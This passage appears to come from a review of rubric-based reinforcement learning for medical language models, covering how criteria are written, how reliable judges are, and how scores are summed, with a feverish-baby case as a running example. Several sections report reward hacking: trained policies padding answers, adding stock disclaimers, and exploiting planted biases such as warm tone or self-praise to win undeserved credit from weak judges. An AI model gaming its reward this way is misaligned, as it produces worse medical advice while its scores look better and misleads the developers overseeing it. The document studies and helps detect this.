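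Because not all 29 criteria suit every conversation, a language model rates each one from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the highest-rated ones, an average of 11.5 per conversation. During training, an answer gains a point for each positive criterion it meets and loses a point for each negative one it meets, regardless of medical importance. The reward is the average of these points. Yang and colleagues then scored the trained models on HealthBench's own criteria. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on health data tasks, where 1 is a perfect score.

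| Criteria used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| One general instruction to follow the user's request | 0.278 |
| Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question | 0.321 |
| Health-SCORE, relevant criteria only | 0.345 |
| Health-SCORE, all 29 criteria | 0.051 |

Training with all 29 criteria was far worse than training with no medical criteria, probably because some were too specific. For example, "The answer should provide a combination therapy" presumably suited the cases it came from but would be bad advice in most others. If a user only wants a note reformatted, this criterion rewards the model for inventing a treatment plan.

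Training with only relevant criteria had the opposite effect in one example, where a user asked for a structured clinical note about a child with an ear infection. Before training, Qwen3-32B added examination findings the user had never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25. After training, it used only the facts supplied and scored 0.82. Its answers also became shorter on average, so it was not simply meeting more criteria by writing more.

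Yang and colleagues describe these results as competitive with training on HealthBench's original, question-specific criteria. But the test may not be fully independent, because the criteria for the test conversations seem to have gone into the general list too, though only in a diluted form. The experts checked 500 assignments, or 10% of the total, which implies about 5,000 criteria, roughly as many as the theme's 477 conversations have in total. CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of safety and effectiveness with its own criteria, is a cleaner test. On an English translation of it, Qwen3-8B scored 0.418 with the relevant criteria and 0.263 with all 29, and Health-SCORE did better than the other kinds of criteria that Yang and colleagues compared.

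General criteria depend more on the judge's medical knowledge. Another criterion on the list requires the response to follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". Applying it to the feverish baby would require knowledge of the guideline.

### Criteria modelled on a benchmark

Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, to write the criteria for their training questions, and no physicians wrote or revised them. For each dialogue between a doctor and a patient, their system, ORBIT, searches for similar conversations among the 4,000 in HealthBench that are not in the Hard subset. It gives DeepSeek-R1 three complete rubrics and 15 other criteria as examples, and the model writes an average of about twelve new criteria for the dialogue, each worth between −10 and +10 points.

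Training on about 2,000 dialogues with such criteria raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5, and training on 28,000 dialogues brought it to 37.3. The smaller run also raised the model's score on emergency referrals from 9.3 to 39.9, but its communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 45.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to safety constraints in the rubrics.

In a set of runs scored by a different judge, the model's score rose from 7.2 to 17.9 with retrieved examples, but only to 10.7 without them. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 tended to write stock criteria, such as asking how long the symptoms had lasted, and repeated them word for word across unrelated cases. Given the same instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote criteria that led to a score of 20.2, while GPT-5-Chat's criteria were more generic, covered fewer mistakes, and led to a score of 12.3.

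Model-written examples may be able to replace examples from physicians, but they can cost more. Wang and colleagues had several models write and filter a set of examples, and training then worked about as well as with HealthBench's examples (15.6 against 15.3 after the same number of steps). They estimate the cost at about $4,000 per 1,000 criteria, compared with $50 for reusing HealthBench, which excludes the cost of making HealthBench. At two minutes a review, ClinAlign's physicians cost between $108 and $308 per 1,000 criteria if its finished rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria each. That is less than the all-model alternative, though it excludes the cost of GPT-5.1's drafting.

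A physician later reviewed 686 of ORBIT's criteria, from 60 cases chosen because language-model judges had disagreed about them. The physician considered 90.7% of the criteria clinically meaningful, which leaves about one per case that was not. Being meaningful is also a weaker standard than being correct. For example, a criterion on how soon a feverish baby should be seen is meaningful even if it gives the wrong time limit.

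Lyu and colleagues object that criteria derived from a benchmark can lead to overfitting, where the model learns to score well on the benchmark without learning the medicine. Wang and colleagues guarded against the most obvious form of this by leaving the Hard conversations out of training and filtering their examples for overlap. But the training and test rubrics came from the same panel of physicians, so a model could still improve its score by learning what that panel tends to reward. The gains on HealthBench Hard are therefore weaker evidence of better medical advice than similar gains on an unrelated test would be.

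Wang and colleagues suggest that future work start from medical guidelines instead of benchmark rubrics. A system that retrieved NICE's recommendation for the feverish baby could write the two-hour criterion directly from it, and developers could recheck the criterion whenever NICE revised the guideline. Retrieval would have to be precise, because a passage about babies aged three to six months would look very similar but produce the wrong threshold.

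### When physicians or guidelines disagree

ClinAlign required two physicians to agree on every rubric, but two is a small sample. If one in five physicians would object to a criterion, two chosen at random will both accept it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Some disputed criteria will therefore pass the first round, depending on who reviews them.

Some disagreements are only about degree. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a grading tool with ten items, including accuracy, safety, completeness and recognition of uncertainty. Clinicians rate on a four-point scale how far they agree that an output is, for instance, safe. The team developed the tool from 69 publications and three rounds of comments from 23 experts. The first version had broad categories modelled on HealthBench's and combined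 safety and completeness in one item, which the experts had the team split.

Fifteen clinicians then tried OMNI on 250 outputs, which ranged from answers to health questions on Reddit to letters between doctors. Two clinicians gave the same rating only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of output. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged "agree" with "strongly agree", and did the same for disagreement, agreement between clinicians rose to 59.3% to 79.6%. Much of the variation was therefore in strength of opinion, which a yes-or-no criterion doesn't record. In the remaining 20% to 41% of comparisons, the clinicians disagreed about whether the output was good on that point or whether the item applied.

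OMNI's method may explain part of this. Clinicians first imagine what an expert would have written and then rate the output against it, and eight of the fifteen were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. Two careful clinicians who imagine different ideal answers will rate the same output differently. A criterion with a two-hour limit exposes that difference earlier, when the auditing physician can still object to it. The pilot was small, and the clinicians were also investigators on the study, so outside users might agree less.

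Other disagreements come from details the user left out. A conditional criterion can deal with some of these. For example, a response can meet one HealthBench consensus criterion by either asking for the feverish baby's details or giving separate advice for each likely situation.

Guidelines can also differ from country to country, or cover different patients. A criterion based on the American guideline, which covers babies only up to 60 days old, would need the baby's exact age. If the country is known, the rubric can follow its guideline. Otherwise, it can require only what the relevant guidelines have in common, or reward the answer for explaining that advice varies. In their notes on vaccination and screening, Lyu and colleagues recommend mentioning local variation. This suits a question about a vaccine schedule better than one about a feverish baby, because a parent with two hours to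 act needs an instruction, not a comparison of national guidelines.

Some clinical questions have no single right answer. NICE leaves paracetamol for a distressed baby to judgement, so one physician might write a criterion that rewards suggesting it and another might write one that rewards leaving it out. Either criterion would train the model to treat an option as a rule. The rubric above does not score whether an answer suggests paracetamol, and penalises only the claim that a fall in temperature rules out serious illness.

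## Checking answers against the criteria

During training, the judge checks every answer the policy writes against the rubric for its question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions in five passes, with 16 answers to each question per pass. The judge therefore had to check about a million answers and, at roughly 26 criteria per question, give about 26 million verdicts. A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in testing, because the policy can learn to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

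### From an answer to a verdict

Most judges are general-purpose language models following written instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues sent the judge the question, the answer and the whole rubric in one message, and asked for a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict on each criterion. Under their instructions, an answer has to satisfy every part of a criterion, unless the criterion gives examples after words like "such as" or "including", in which case one example is enough.

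These rules affect how physicians should word criteria. An answer that mentions only breathing would meet the criterion "Names signs that call for an ambulance, such as struggling to breathe or being hard to wake". A physician who wants to require both signs should leave out "such as" and join them with "and".

Sending each criterion separately would take many more calls. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on medical answers, the judges' agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

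### Agreement, and with whom

An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows what the judge was compared with. Lyu and colleagues compared the table's four sizes of Qwen3 judge with GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, on 11,446 verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their candidates with the majority vote of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The physicians' figure comes from *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan.

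| Judge | Reference | Agreement on medical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1 | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | GPT-4.1 | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Panel of frontier models | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Panel of frontier models | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Panel of frontier models | 92.1% |
| One physician | Another physician | 75.6% |

Lyu and colleagues used the 32B model for ClinAlign because the much larger one was hardly more accurate. Their test measures only how well the model reproduces GPT-4.1's judgments, including its mistakes. The low kappa for physicians (0.51) does not mean that the models judge better than physicians, since the criteria differ between studies and language models may agree with each other partly because they make the same mistakes.

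GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts, but it agreed with physicians on only 81.6% in a test by Ren (2026). *MAM-AI*, Ren's paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges against 6,853 HealthBench verdicts from physicians. The overall column below covers the cases where the physicians agreed with each other.

| Judge | Where physicians said "not met" | Where physicians said "met" | Overall |
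|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 0% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 44.6% | 96.3% | 88.7% |
| Nemotron-253B | 55.3% | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.9% | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 70.1% | 71.8% |

A program that always answers "met" beats three of the five real judges on overall agreement, because most of the criteria were met. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement, but it marks as met more than half of the criteria that physicians judged unmet.

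Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians' 77%. It was 3.8 points lower, while GPT-5 was nearly 19 points lower. But both judges average 76% across the "not met" and "met" columns, so they separate good answers from bad about equally well and differ mainly in strictness. Matching the physicians' rate makes sense for scoring a finished model. For training, a stricter judge may be better because a policy can exploit undeserved credit, though GPT-5 would also deny credit for 30% of the criteria that answers met.

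Macro-F1 is a single score that a judge cannot raise by always giving the commoner verdict. For "met", the calculation is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the criteria that both judge and physician mark as met, FP those that only the judge does, and FN those that only the physician does. Macro-F1 averages this with the same calculation for "not met". The program that always answers "met" scores 0.92 on one half and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.46.

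By this measure, good judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models that outsiders can audit, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against physicians on 29,511 HealthBench verdicts, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their own judges against medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802, and the members of the panel scored between 0.797 and 0.809, so the panel was no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of online consultations, also found that three frontier judges agreed with a physician panel about as well as they agreed with each other.

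Even good judges differ in strictness. *MedPsy* (2026), a project on small medical models, had three judges score the same answers. The scores varied by judge, but the project's own models kept the same order. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria but stricter on the physician-consensus criteria, so no single correction converts one judge's scores into the other's. The gap between a model's coverage and its appropriateness therefore depends partly on the judge, and scores can be safely compared only when they come from the same judge.

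### What a policy learns from a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens to a judge's mistakes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, on medical or science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The panel scored the answers as a check but never supplied rewards. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, so the results apply more directly to judging than to physician-written criteria.

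The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 82.9% agreement, but that figure doesn't show how often the credit it gave was undeserved. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all the medical criteria it checked and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel judged that the untrained model met about 29% of criteria by weight. If the share is the same by simple count, GPT-4o-mini credited about 33% of criteria, and nearly a third of that credit was wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B shows that about a sixth of its credit was wrong.

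To follow these mistakes through training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge starts crediting three of the criteria for the feverish baby.

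| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen in person within two hours | 10 | All three reject |
| Explains that 38 °C or more is high risk under three months | 5 | All three accept |
| Asks whether the baby has had a vaccination recently | 2 | Two reject, one accepts |

The exploitation rate is 10 / (10 + 5 + 2), or 59%. The vaccination criterion does not count as an error because one panel model accepted it, which makes the measure conservative. The actual calculation sums the weights across 300 test questions.

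With the weak judge, the panel rejected a growing share of what the policy had apparently just learned. The rate rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

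Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. Its score on 1,000 HealthBench questions, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9 and finished at 31.6. The weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, so a developer watching only that number would have seen no reason to stop.

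### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion but the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and described each mistake in a sentence, and the team grouped these descriptions into three kinds of mistake. The examples below illustrate each kind with the case of the feverish baby.

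| Kind of mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Tells the parent to call an ambulance if the baby is struggling to breathe or is hard to wake | Mentions only breathing |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains that 38 °C or more is high risk in a baby under three months | Says to go to hospital now but gives no reason |
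| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | Tells the parent to have the baby seen in person within two hours | Says to see a doctor soon |

The last example is the most dangerous, because "soon" could mean tomorrow. Splitting the ambulance criterion in two would prevent the first mistake.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that language models in general have difficulty checking criteria, rather than each having its own weaknesses. The proportions might also be similar because one model described all the mistakes and may have used similar terms for them.

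In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) give a medical example of undeserved credit. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. GPT-4o-mini's rate was therefore only 11 points lower after deleting the required content than after deleting general statements. Some of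 the original credit was probably undeserved, which would make these judges look less sensitive to deletions than they are, but would not make them more accurate.

### A signal to stop training

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They called it the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy answers normally with how it answers when it can see the rubric:

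1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in its instructions.
3. Calculate how probable it finds the same answers with only the question.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second, using the average logarithm of the probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

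gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

Suppose the averages are −0.8 with only the question and −0.5 with the rubric. The gap is −0.3, so seeing the rubric makes each token of such an answer about 1.35 times as probable on average. As the policy learns to write these answers without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric, regardless of how the judge's reward changes.

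Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). In the weak medical run, both were at their best at step 250. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was best gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the ideal stopping point, while stopping according to the training judge's reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

The method works because the policy can write good answers when it knows the criteria. On medical questions, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The best checkpoint of the weak run reached only 0.38 without the rubric. The model can already satisfy most criteria when given them, so much of the difficulty in training is learning which ones matter for a question. But the gap between scores with and without the rubric can only show whether the policy is learning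 the rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap will close as the answers get worse.

### Correct verdicts, worse answers

This can happen even with a good judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

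Without the rubric, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. All three judge models agreed on the direction of change in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. However, their instructions included a criterion of sorts, which may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model. They said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer with none, which is a reasonable standard for medicine.

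Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, made up 90.2% of the weight. Those that forbid something or require the judge to verify that the answer is correct made up 8.6%. During training, the policy's success rate on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

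Safety disclaimers improved the most, with success rising from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel rated the trained answers as slightly less safe. A model can learn to add "consult a healthcare provider" to every answer without getting better at recognizing who needs a doctor within two hours.

The illustrative rubric for the feverish baby is less one-sided, with 18 of its 53 points (34%) assigned to mistakes. But it would still not penalize a wrong dose of paracetamol, because it doesn't list that mistake. Even physicians who can list what an answer needs cannot foresee every mistake it might contain.

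The trained model's answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For the same question, checkpoints that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to give longer answers, with more factual claims and more incorrect claims. The proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly varied with the number of criteria met, so the model apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish the cause. They did not test whether training on a rebalanced rubric improved the answers. They ran each configuration only once, so another run might give different figures, and their reference throughout was a panel of models that may share the training judges' mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests instead that the main cause is adding up separate criteria.

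The pattern was weaker on HealthBench questions, where inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. When the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in 57% of the 718 cases without a tie, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that cannot explain the ratings given without a rubric, because these judges saw no criteria and the policy had trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases. The questions probably made a difference, since answers to the HealthBench questions became only 1.7 times as long.

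*ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of training on consensus rubrics, comes closer to testing the cause. It compared yes-or-no verdicts with a three-state verdict that gives negative credit for incorrect content. The yes-or-no runs had higher training rewards (0.780 to 0.802, against about 0.75), but with the same rubrics they averaged lower on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). The full method, which includes the three-state verdict, also produced the shortest answers of any variant compared. This supports the idea that penalizing errors reduces the reward for padding, although the two-point difference in test scores is small.

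### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's habits the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias themselves. One judge scored each answer on its rubric, and a second looked for an irrelevant feature:

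reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers added a bonus to the rubric score when an answer had a certain feature, which was a particular choice of words, a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on a general instruction-following dataset. They recorded the bonus and the rubric score separately, so they could see when the bonus began to rise without the rubric score. They dated the start of reward hacking to the point where the gap between the two had widened and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

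| Bias added on HealthBench | Hacking began at step | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 47.4 |
| Choice of words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Warm tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so training with a judge that rewarded a warm tone improved it very little, and training with a judge that rewarded self-praise made it worse.

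The policy took much longer to exploit some biases than others. In the first 60 steps, warm closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, so ordinary training did nothing to discourage them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took hundreds of steps longer to start exploiting it. Changing the size of the bonus did not alter this pattern, though a larger bonus usually made the hacking start earlier. A short trial run could therefore miss the most damaging bias in the table.

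Two of the eight runs, warm tone on the instruction-following data and fixed layout on HealthBench, showed no reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues think these features were too rare in the answers for the policy to discover within the training time. A flawed judge does not always lead to reward hacking, so a run without hacking does not prove that the judge is sound.

These experiments are stronger evidence of cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, because the bias was the only deliberate difference between runs. But the biases were artificial and easier to spot than a real judge's tendency to accept "soon" for "within two hours" would be. The rubric score also came from a model, though on a small sample it differed from the researchers' own scores by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

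### Checks to run

Before training, developers can have physicians grade a sample of answers against the training criteria, then compare the judge's verdicts with theirs, separately for "met" and "not met". *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a pass mark for the judge. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's, and their majority vote served as the reference. The judge passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. A smaller sample widens the interval and makes the second condition easier to meet, so developers should fix the sample size in advance and make it large enough to include plenty of failures.

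Fan and Yoon's deletion test needs physicians only to spot-check the edits. If developers delete the two-hour instruction from a good answer about the feverish baby, the judge should no longer give credit for it. If the judge still gives credit, developers can reword the criterion, change the judge, or require it to find the relevant content first. Fan and Yoon took the last approach. They asked for separate scores on whether the answer met the criterion, contained the required content and had support for it, then used the lowest. Removing these checks, along with a related cap on unsupported claims, lowered their model's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard by 1.22 points in a single training run.

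A similar test covers the whole reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them with a conventional rubric reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Developers who see figures like these should fix the reward before training. They can also add up the rubric weight that penalizes mistakes.

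During training, a second judge from a different model family than the training judge should score a fixed set of questions at regular checkpoints. In the same study, a judge related to the training judge measured a smaller drop in appropriateness than an unrelated one did. After training, the related judge passed answers that the unrelated judge failed on nearly half of the physician criteria, up from about a quarter before. If a second judge is too expensive to run often, developers can use the self-internalization gap to help decide when to stop. Reviewers, ideally physicians, can then compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric to catch problems that the criteria leave out.

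Someone should also read the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues recommend comparing high-scoring answers from early and late in training, identifying any new habit, and counting how often it appears at checkpoints in between. Reading only the latest answers can reveal a habit but not when it began, which developers need to know to choose an earlier version of the model. An AI agent that followed this procedure without access to the hidden bonus placed the start of hacking within six steps of the reference range in all six runs where it occurred, for about five cents a run. A simpler monitor that checked a fixed sample of checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six.

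## Combining the criteria into one score

GRPO needs a single reward for each answer, so developers have to combine the judge's verdicts on ten or thirty criteria. Most developers add up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets. This method is simple and raises benchmark scores, but an answer that misses a referral can make up the lost points with enough minor advice.

### The weighted sum

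Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard rule:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Each criterion gets a verdict of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts divided by the total weight, which keeps it between 0 and 1 and makes scores comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. The team also tried a whole-list score, in which the judge reads all the criteria and rates the answer once, from 1 to 10.

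For the main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 questions, working from a reference answer to each. GPT-4o labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earned the points. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. On HealthBench, training on the whole-list score gave results up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. Training on the weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but by less than training on the whole-list score did, and the team warns that fixed weights are hard to tune and can be brittle. In an earlier version of the work, the scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions were 0.249 with ratings without a rubric and 0.319 with the whole-list score, according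 to Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* page.

A second experiment used HealthBench's own questions, with 3,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. All the rubric runs in this table used the whole-list score.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9 |
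| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from a good reference answer. Without that answer, the model's rubrics were barely more useful than a simple comparison with the reference. The weights made little difference. In a separate set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2.

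All of these scores measure coverage, so they cannot show whether the model got the main decision right.

### Five easy items and one missed referral

In the earlier example, a parent's two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A short answer gives the two-hour instruction and the signs that call for an ambulance. A long answer is friendly and thorough but never says that the baby needs to be seen. The rubric below is invented, but its weights for essential and optional criteria come from Gunjal and colleagues.

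| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen in person within two hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Names signs that call for an ambulance | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Advises regular fluids | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises checking on the baby during the night | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about a recent vaccination | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
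| Lists common causes of fever | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges the parent's worry | 0.3 | Not met | Met |

The weights add up to 3.5. The short answer scores 2.0 / 3.5 = 0.57 and the long one scores 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71, so training would reinforce the long answer, which leaves the baby at home. The long answer loses 1.0 on the referral but gains 1.5 from the five optional items, and four of those items would have been enough for it to outscore the short answer.

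Gunjal and colleagues tell the rubric-writing model that an answer is invalid if it misses an essential criterion. The sum cannot represent this rule, because missing an essential item only lowers the score by 1.0, and meeting one important item and one optional item can offset that.

### What a model learns from the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether models exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, whose model-written rubrics have 20 to 30 criteria each, with the weighted sum as the reward. A model from a different family than the training judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results, and the researchers averaged the scores over three training runs.

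Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in training. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness on a sample of 300 questions had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

The trained model wrote about 11,700 characters per answer, up from 3,000. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

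DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on emergency referrals about as well as they agreed with each other (0.65 for both, on a measure similar to macro-F1). It did worse on criteria about how complex a response should be, at 0.45 against 0.57 between physicians. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because a judge related to the training judge measured a fall of only 8 points.

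The researchers could see the problem before training. In their test of edited answers, described earlier, merely naming an item raised the reward, while deleting the key recommendation barely changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward (+0.3 on a scale of 0 to 100), because no criterion prohibited it. In a related test on training questions, adding correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for gained 22.7 points.

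A little algebra explains why such a reward favours padding. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and W is the total weight, then

expected reward = sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ) / W

extra reward per unit increase in pᵢ = wᵢ / W

In the example, this rate is 0.29 for the referral and 0.09 for the advice about fluids, whatever else the answer contains. The referral adds more to the score, but it requires the policy to recognize that this baby is at high risk. Any model can easily mention fluids, and five such items together add 0.43.

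A judge's mistakes can shrink the referral's advantage further. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight multiplied by the difference between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose the judge credits the referral in 90% of answers that contain it, but also in 60% of those that only say "see a doctor soon". Its effective weight is 1.0 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.30. If the judge credits the fluids criterion in 98% of answers that meet it and 3% of those that don't, its effective weight is 0.3 × (0.98 − 0.03) = 0.285, so the referral affects the expected reward only slightly more than the fluids do.

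Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to remove these differences did not help. For one judge, rescaling the raw scores reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it also magnified the noise in criteria that the judge handles badly. They got better rankings by capping extreme scores, but they tested training with this method only on writing tasks.

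### Length, weights, judge and drift

Long answers are an obvious possible cause, since one of the consensus criteria penalises a referral lost in verbose text, so the researchers repeated the training with half the answer limit. They also tried changing the weights and adding a KL penalty to keep the policy closer to the starting model.

| Training on the weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage |
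|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Half the answer limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. A shorter answer can still spend its space on the wrong things.

The researchers adjusted the weights by tripling those of critical criteria, ignoring duplicates and formatting, and penalising needless tests. This did not help, perhaps because all the criteria were still added into one score. In the feverish baby's case, tripling both essential weights would put the short answer ahead, at 6.0 / 7.5 against 4.5 / 7.5, but a rubric with 25 minor items would close the gap. A much heavier weight might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

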